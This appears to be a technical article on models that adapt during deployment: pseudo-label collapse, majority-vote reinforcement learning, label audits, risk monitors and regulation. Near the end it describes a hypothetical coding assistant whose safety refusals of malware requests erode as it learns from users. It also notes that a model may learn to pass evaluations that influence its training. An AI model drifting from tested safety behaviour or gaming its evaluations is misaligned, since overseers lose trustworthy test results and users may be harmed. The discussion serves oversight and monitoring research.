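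new stored average = (1 − α) × old stored average + α × average of inputs with that label

Suppose cars average 0, lorries average 2, and a share ε of the vehicles labelled "car" are lorries. If those lorries are typical of their class, the inputs labelled "car" average 2ε. A stored average of 0.2 for cars therefore moves closer to the lorries if ε is above 10%. The boundary moves too, so the classifier mistakes more lorries for cars, which raises ε further. If this continues until every vehicle is labelled "car", the stored average for cars settles at 1, the average of all the vehicles. No inputs are then labelled "lorry", so nothing in the data can restore the class.

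Their mathematical model takes the rising error rate as given, so it does not predict how often real models collapse. It does show that the risk of collapse depends on the mix of classes, the distance between them, the size of each update and the error rate of the pseudo-labels. Batches dominated by a few classes are especially risky, and a fixed camera may produce many of them, for instance when a traffic jam fills an hour of video with cars.

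### Balancing the pseudo-labels

*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents SCALAR, a method intended to prevent classes from disappearing from a model's predictions. SCALAR keeps a record of recent predictions and rescales their probabilities until every class has about the same total. If the model has predicted "car" for nearly every recent image, the rescaling gives more weight to the other classes. The model then trains partly on the rescaled probabilities.

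They tested EATA with and without SCALAR on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs. Most of the images came from a small group of classes, and which classes dominated, and by how much, changed during the stream. They counted a run as collapsed if the model's error on clean photographs afterwards was above 95%.

| Learning rate | Method | Error on the stream | Error on clean images afterwards | Collapsed runs |
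|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | EATA | 50.8% | 18.8% | 0 of 3 |
| Stable | EATA with SCALAR | 49.6% | 18.0% | 0 of 3 |
| Aggressive | EATA | 77.0% | 67.0% | 4 of 8 |
| Aggressive | EATA with SCALAR | 57.0% | 21.1% | 0 of 8 |

If SCALAR made no difference and the 16 aggressive runs were independent, all four collapses would fall among the eight uncontrolled runs about 4% of the time. The reduction in error is therefore probably real, but the set-up exaggerates the danger for a careful operator. The aggressive learning rate was 60 times the stable one, and Amar and Lindenbaum switched off EATA's own protection against this kind of failure, a penalty on moving away from the original weights. Even with SCALAR, error on the stream was higher at the aggressive setting than with either method at the stable rate.

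Another test used half the aggressive learning rate, and the same 50 classes dominated its stream of about 446,000 images. EATA's error rose from 58.1% on the first of five passes to 78.6% on the last, and one of three runs still collapsed. With SCALAR, the error was 49.3% on the first pass and 48.7% on the last.

Balancing makes adaptation less effective when the imbalance is real. Amar and Lindenbaum also tested a stream that contained only 50 of the 1,000 classes. With a low learning rate, EATA alone lowered its error from 51.2% to 44.2% over five passes as it specialised in those classes. With SCALAR, the error fell only from 51.6% to 48.7%, because the method kept assigning probability to the 950 classes that never appeared. Giving SCALAR the true mix of classes removed this disadvantage, but an operator without labels would not normally know that mix.

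### Majority votes in language models

Language models can also create their own training answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on test questions without showing them the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and the software takes the most common final answer as the pseudo-label. A response whose final answer matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. Reinforcement learning then changes the weights to make rewarded responses more likely.

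The table shows the average share of correct answers on three mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, before and after this training. The researchers trained and tested a separate copy of the model on each of the four.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before → after | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% → 40.2% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
| AMC | 35.6% → 68.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% |
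| MATH-500 | 46.7% → 83.4% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| GPQA | 29.1% → 27.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Voting can improve a model that is usually wrong, as long as its mistakes vary. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. The vote will usually pick the correct answer, and training can raise that answer's share towards 100%. But if the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will usually pick that wrong answer, and training will make the correct answer rarer.

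A wrong majority can become right during training. Zuo and colleagues found that majority votes became more accurate as training went on, and that the trained models did better than the original model's majority votes. Training on one set of questions also improved results on the others, so what a model learns from questions with correct majorities can help it with different questions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong vote. A small sample may by chance miss the answer that the model gives most often. Or the model's most common answer may itself be wrong. More responses help with the first problem and aggravate the second. For a question with two possible answers, the vote is correct with these probabilities:

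| Model's chance of a correct response | Vote of 5 | Vote of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | about 95% |
| 40% | 32% | about 5% |

Without outside evidence, there is generally no way to tell which row applies, because a wrong majority may be just as large and consistent as a correct one. Wang and colleagues therefore address only the first problem. Their method updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close, and it matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

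Other papers offer related remedies. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting amplifies noise when agreement is weak. Its method accepts a majority answer as correct only under strict conditions, and also trains the model to avoid answers that are probably wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a vote discards information about the minority answers, one of which may be correct. Strict conditions can exclude close votes, but a mistake that the model makes confidently and systematically would still pass them.

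In their review of earlier studies, Wang and colleagues cite reports of collapse under this kind of training, improvements from rewards that had little to do with correctness, and warnings that models may have memorised test questions. A higher score after training on majority votes is therefore not enough to show that the votes were correct.

### Training on generated data

A model's outputs can also become ordinary training data, for example when a company trains a new language model on web pages that an older one helped to write. The new model can learn the older one's errors just by learning to predict this text, without any pseudo-labels.

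A model trained repeatedly on its own output can lose variety. Suppose a model fits a bell curve to 100 real values, generates 100 new values from that curve, fits another curve to those, and keeps repeating the process. A small sample tends to contain too few extreme values, so each fitted curve tends to be slightly too narrow. With the usual fitting method, the variance shrinks by an average of 1% per round. It averages 37% of the original after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. The centre of the curve also shifts, because each round adds its own sampling error.

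This result depends on replacing all the real data in every round. If half of the 100 values in each round are fresh real ones, the average variance settles at about 99% of the original and the centre stays close to its true position. Larger samples also slow the loss, and with 10,000 values instead of 100, the variance shrinks by only 0.01% per round. The danger is therefore greatest for rare kinds of input, which supply few examples even in a large dataset.

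## Checks that limit the damage

Operators can limit the damage from unlabelled data by letting only a replica learn from it and changing the deployed model only after a test on true labels. Labels cost money, so operators also have to decide when to buy them, how many to buy and how to act on the test result.

### Three roles

The loss gap between the frozen reference and the replica measures how far the inputs have moved since release, including any slow drift. The replica keeps its weights from one window to the next, so its loss on a new window, before it trains on that window, shows how much the inputs differ from recent ones. The deployed model keeps its weights until a new version does better on labelled examples.

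Engineers can take the normal range of both signals from control replicas and ordinary days. Each combination then justifies a different first response.

| Loss gap since release | Replica's loss on new inputs | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Inputs have not changed, though the labelling rules may have | Continue routine label audits |
| Low | High | Release conditions have returned, as on the first clear day after a foggy winter | Investigate the inputs |
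| High | Low | Slow drift, or an earlier shift that has lasted | Buy labels for a random sample |
| High | High | A sudden move to new conditions | Investigate, buy labels and restrict use until they arrive |

Restricting use might mean sending foggy images to a person. Once the labels arrive, engineers can score the deployed model and its previous version on the same examples. If the deployed model's error is still within the tolerance, as after the road resurfacing, they can leave the model unchanged. To stop needless alarms, they can freeze a second reference at that date while keeping the first. If the error is too high and the previous version does better, they should roll back. If both versions do badly, rolling back won't help, and engineers need to update the model using labelled examples from the new conditions.

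### Random label audits

In a random audit, every recent input has the same chance of selection, and a person labels the selected ones. If the model has accuracy p and the audit uses n independent inputs, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 90% accuracy, 200 labels give a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, and 800 labels give 2.1. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so a margin of one point would take about 3,460. These figures assume that the labelled frames are independent, so 200 frames from the same traffic jam would give a much less precise estimate.

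An average can also hide a failure in a small group. If 5% of the pictures were taken at night, a sample of 200 contains about ten of them, and the margin of error for night-time accuracy is nearly 19 points. Sampling day and night pictures separately fixes this.

Comparing two versions of a model takes fewer labels if both are tested on the same examples. Suppose that, on 800 labelled images, a new version corrects 40 of the deployed model's mistakes and makes eight new ones. The new version is four percentage points more accurate, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. With a separate sample of 800 images for each version, the margin would be about 2.7 points.

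Checking only the inputs on which the model is unsure, to save labels, gives a misleading estimate of its overall accuracy. Suppose the model is confident on 8,000 of 10,000 images and gets 98% of those right, and is unsure on the other 2,000 and gets 58% right. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but an audit of only the unsure images would give about 58%, and an audit of only the confident ones about 98%. Labelling more images from the same group would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate. An audit of unsure images would also miss any mistakes the model makes confidently, such as those caused by the new scooter rule.

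The operator can still use confidence to guide an audit if they select images at random within each confidence group. They could label 100 images from each group and weight the results by 0.8 and 0.2. This gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy with a margin of about 2.9 points, compared with 4.2 points from 200 labels spread evenly across all the images.

### Checking repeatedly

Frequent audits make false alarms more likely, as testing many features does. If each daily audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 independent audits is 79%. Adding new labels to the old ones and recalculating doesn't solve this. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated 1,000 runs of yes-or-no results. An ordinary bound designed for a 10% error rate stayed within that rate when they checked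 it once, but soon exceeded it when they recalculated it as results arrived.

Their method uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. The bounds are wider than ordinary ones, but the operator can check them at any time. The test compares two numbers:

- U, an upper bound on the model's error before release, which is wrong with probability at most δ_S
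- L_t, a lower bound on its average error during the first t steps of deployment. The probability that this bound is ever wrong is at most δ_T

The alarm goes off when L_t > U + ε, where ε is the rise in error that the operator will tolerate. If the average error never rises by more than ε, the probability of any alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T, however long the monitoring lasts.

The guarantee requires independent inputs, true labels and a loss with a fixed maximum, such as one that is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The labels can arrive late, and the inputs can shift in any way.

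Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can avoid raising an alarm over visible shifts that do little damage. They tried it on three distortions of handwritten digits, with an allowed rise in error of ten percentage points. Only translation, which moves the digit in a random direction, consistently did enough harm to trigger the alarm, although it looked the mildest of the three to a person. In tests on foggy photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently harmed the monitored model.

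However, an average over the whole deployment responds slowly to a shift after a long good period. If a model's error rate is 5% for 1,000 images and then rises to 25%, its average error passes 10% after another 334 images. If the good period had lasted 10,000 images, it would take 3,334. The lower bound on the average takes even longer to pass 10%. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them does. This limits how often false alarms occur on average, but no longer guarantees a small chance of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay is shorter for more harmful shifts.

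### Combining true and machine-made labels

The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* extends this test to cases where labels are scarce. A second model labels many inputs cheaply, and a few true labels correct its bias. At each step, the estimated error is:

estimate = η × A + B − η × C

A is the deployed model's average loss on the unlabelled inputs, scored against the machine-made labels. B is its average loss on the labelled inputs, scored against the true labels, and C is its loss on those same inputs, scored against machine-made labels. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model.

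Suppose η is 1 and the deployed model disagrees with the machine-made labels on 14% of the unlabelled images. On the labelled images, it disagrees with the machine-made labels on 13%, but its true error is 10%. The machine-made labels therefore overstate the error by three points, and the corrected estimate is 14 + 10 − 13 = 11%.

A and C have the same expected value, so they cancel on average, and the estimate is unbiased however bad the second model is. A good second model makes the estimate more precise. With the best choice of η, the variance of an audit with n true labels and N machine-made ones is multiplied by:

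1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

Here ρ is the correlation between the loss on true labels and the loss on machine-made ones. With 200 true labels, 10,000 machine-made ones and ρ = 0.8, the margin of error at 90% accuracy falls from 4.2 to 2.5 percentage points. With no correlation, the best η is 0 and the method becomes an ordinary audit.

The paper proves the same limit on false alarms that Podkopaev and Ramdas do, without assuming anything about the quality of the machine-made labels. But the proof requires true labels for a random sample of the current inputs at every step, and η must depend only on earlier data.

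In the main experiments, each step supplied one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. As noise increased in a set of photographs, the average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test using only true labels at about step 800. In a question-answering experiment with a language model, the error passed the limit at step 280 and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The machine-made labels therefore saved only 30 to 40 true labels out of hundreds. The quality of the labelling model made more difference. In the question-answering experiment, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest.

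The deployed model can also supply the labels, but its predictions then always match them, so counting errors gives no information. The paper instead used the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the label. This triggered the alarm earlier, at about step 760 instead of 790.

### Monitoring an adapting model without labels

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, built an alarm for models that keep updating their weights on unlabelled inputs. It uses no labels from deployment. The software flags an answer as doubtful if the model's confidence in it is below a threshold. The true error rate is then:

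error = share flagged − share flagged but correct + share wrong but not flagged

Without labels, the method can measure only the share of answers that are flagged. To estimate the error, it subtracts the share that were flagged but correct before release, and it ignores wrong answers that aren't flagged. This gives a lower bound on the error. For example, if 5% of answers before release were flagged but correct, and the software now flags 25%, the bound is 20%.

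This bound is valid only if the share of answers that are correct but flagged during deployment is no larger than the sum of two shares: answers that were correct but flagged before release, and answers that are now wrong but not flagged. Suppose fog makes the model unsure of many correct answers. The 25% of answers now flagged might consist of 15% that are correct and 10% that are wrong, with another 2% wrong but not flagged. The true error is then 12%, below the supposed lower bound of 20%. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that only labels from deployment can verify the assumption. Even when the assumption holds, it protects only against false alarms. The scooter rule would add confident errors without adding flags, so the alarm would not go off.

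The assumption usually held in their experiments on noisy photographs, school portraits and satellite images. With four adaptation methods, the alarm went off within 25 steps under the strongest noise. It stayed silent on ordinary photographs and on satellite images, where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. It also detected collapse when the team set Tent's learning rate too high and the model began to assign every image to one class. After each update, the software resets the confidence threshold by testing the new model on 1,000 labelled examples from before release. This probably helps it detect collapse, because a collapsed model gets most of those examples wrong too.

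The alarm failed under severe shifts for adaptation methods that change only a model's last layer, because the model's confidence varied too little between right and wrong answers. Replacing confidence with the distance between an image's features and the nearest class gave a better bound. With a fixed model, the assumption failed throughout the test under the strongest noise. The alarm never went off in the prediction-powered paper's test of a fixed model on noisy photographs. It is therefore a poor substitute for label audits of a fixed deployed model.

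### Choosing a response automatically

A drift-to-action controller chooses what to do after an alarm. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes one with seven options, each with a cost in arbitrary units.

| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Recalibrate the model's confidence | 0.2 |
| Pass uncertain inputs to a person or another fallback | 0.3 |
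| Adapt the model on unlabelled inputs | 1.0 |
| Roll back to an earlier version | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12.0 |
| Request labels | 0.05 each |

The controller uses changes in the model's features, confidence and calibration to estimate the probability of each kind of drift. A random label audit then gives an upper bound on the current error. If the bound is below a limit (20% in the experiments), the controller picks an action that suits the likely drift and uses few resources. Above the limit, the controller sends inputs to the fallback and schedules a rollback or retraining.

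The guarantee requires a bounded loss and an audit that selects inputs uniformly at random, either from the whole recent window or within groups fixed in advance. The operator can use the results of earlier labels to decide how many to buy, but cannot choose inputs by the model's confidence. By the published formula, bringing the bound down to 20% would take about 180 labels in the first window and about 310 in the hundredth, even if none revealed an error.

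The audit covers a past window because labels arrive late. In the experiments the delay was 50 steps, so the audit could not detect a shift in the latest 50 inputs. The controller may also adapt the deployed model right after a good audit, in which case the audit tested the old version. The three-role arrangement avoids this second problem by testing each new version before release.

Lamaakal and colleagues report that, on a stream of tissue slides from several hospitals, the error never exceeded the limit with the full controller. It exceeded the limit on seven steps without the label audit and on 46 steps with alarms alone. These results are hard to interpret because the paper also reports that the full controller took 62 steps after a drift to bring the error back under the limit, and by its own definitions all of those steps should count as violations. The action costs are a useful way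 to set out the decision, but the experiments are weak evidence that the controller makes it well.

### Testing an update before release

A new version should pass tests on both recent and old examples. The old examples reveal forgetting, and the recent ones show whether the update helps in the new conditions. The recent examples need true labels, because if the model's own answers were used as labels, its repeated mistakes would count as correct. *Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) used both recent and old examples for systems that inspect glass bottles and printed ice-lolly sticks. Its method trains on the model's own labels, after removing images on which the model is unsure and images that differ too much from the original data, which a variational autoencoder helps to find. Less than 9% of the wrong labels remained after this filtering. Performance on production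 images rose by up to 14%, without a loss on the original validation data.

Some operators can build labelled tests instead of paying people to label images. Rastikerdar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation*, describe a wildlife camera that pastes stored pictures of animals onto current backgrounds. The species in each stored picture is already known, so the camera can use these images to test its model, and it retrains the model only if accuracy has fallen. This method needed half as many updates as retraining on a schedule, and accuracy was up to 1.5% higher. The test can detect problems caused by snow on the ground, but not those caused by winter coats that are missing from the stored pictures.

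### Resets, replay and limits on change

Engineers can also limit how far a learning network moves between tests. They can restore its release weights at regular intervals, mix old data into its training (replay), or penalise changes to its weights. A simple penalty adds the squared distance from the release weights θ₀ to the training loss:

loss = loss on new inputs + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

| Method | What it helps to prevent | What it costs |
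|---|---|---|
| Regular resets | Errors building up over many windows | The network loses useful learning and has to adapt again |
| Replay | Forgetting earlier conditions | Storage, computation and slower adaptation |
| Limits on weight change | Large departures from the tested model | The network may be unable to learn a real change fully |

The earlier monitor learns the mean of its inputs. If that mean moves from 0 to 3, the penalty keeps the monitor's estimate at 1.5, with λ = 1 and squared error. Replay with 40% old data gives 1.8. A monitor that resets to 0 and then corrects 10% of its error per step reaches 1.95 after ten steps. Replay has an advantage in a more flexible network, which can learn the old and new conditions separately instead of averaging them.

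Resets were enough to prevent the long-run collapses in *RDumb*, but a single bad update can still harm answers before the next reset. A small change in the weights can also do harm if it moves an important decision boundary. None of the three methods checks whether the answers are right, so none can replace a labelled test. In the slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan argues that larger models, replay and low-rank adaptation have made forgetting less of a problem, but that most current solutions work for a single round of learning rather than repeated rounds.

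A replica trained on users' inputs may also memorise some of them. A language-model replica could reproduce a phone number from a message even after the operator has deleted the original. Hiding the replica's outputs from users reduces this risk, but anyone with access to its weights might still recover the text. Operators can remove personal details before training, restrict access to the replica, and delete its weights after each window. Replay makes the problem worse because the operator must also keep old inputs.

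### Evaluating models that learn in use

A safety evaluation tests a particular set of weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that the evaluation's results stop being valid once the model starts learning from users. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant that passes tests for refusing to write malware. Some users object to a refusal and say they are security professionals, often truthfully. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often, even when a request is dangerous, so that six months later the original test results no longer describe its behaviour.

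Repeating the tests is only a partial check. Chan points out that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually, and a model may learn to pass them if the results influence its training. Engineers can make this less likely by keeping test questions and results out of the training data.

The Oxford article also suggests that regulators could require a new evaluation when a model moves too far from its tested state, or detailed logs of what it has learned. Developers could keep the parts of a model that govern safety separate from the parts that learn. The article acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed and that leading models do not yet learn continually at scale. Its scenarios are based on argument rather than measurement. Chan cites some related evidence from ordinary fine-tuning, where training on harmless data weakened a language model's safety behaviour.

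In the three-role arrangement, the tested weights stay in service until engineers approve new ones, so the evaluation results still apply to the deployed model. They may not hold for new kinds of input, so a large loss gap can justify repeating the evaluation.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses some of these risks for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must mitigate any feedback loops that remain. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

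The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on predetermined change control plans covers medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can describe planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one, provided it follows the plan.
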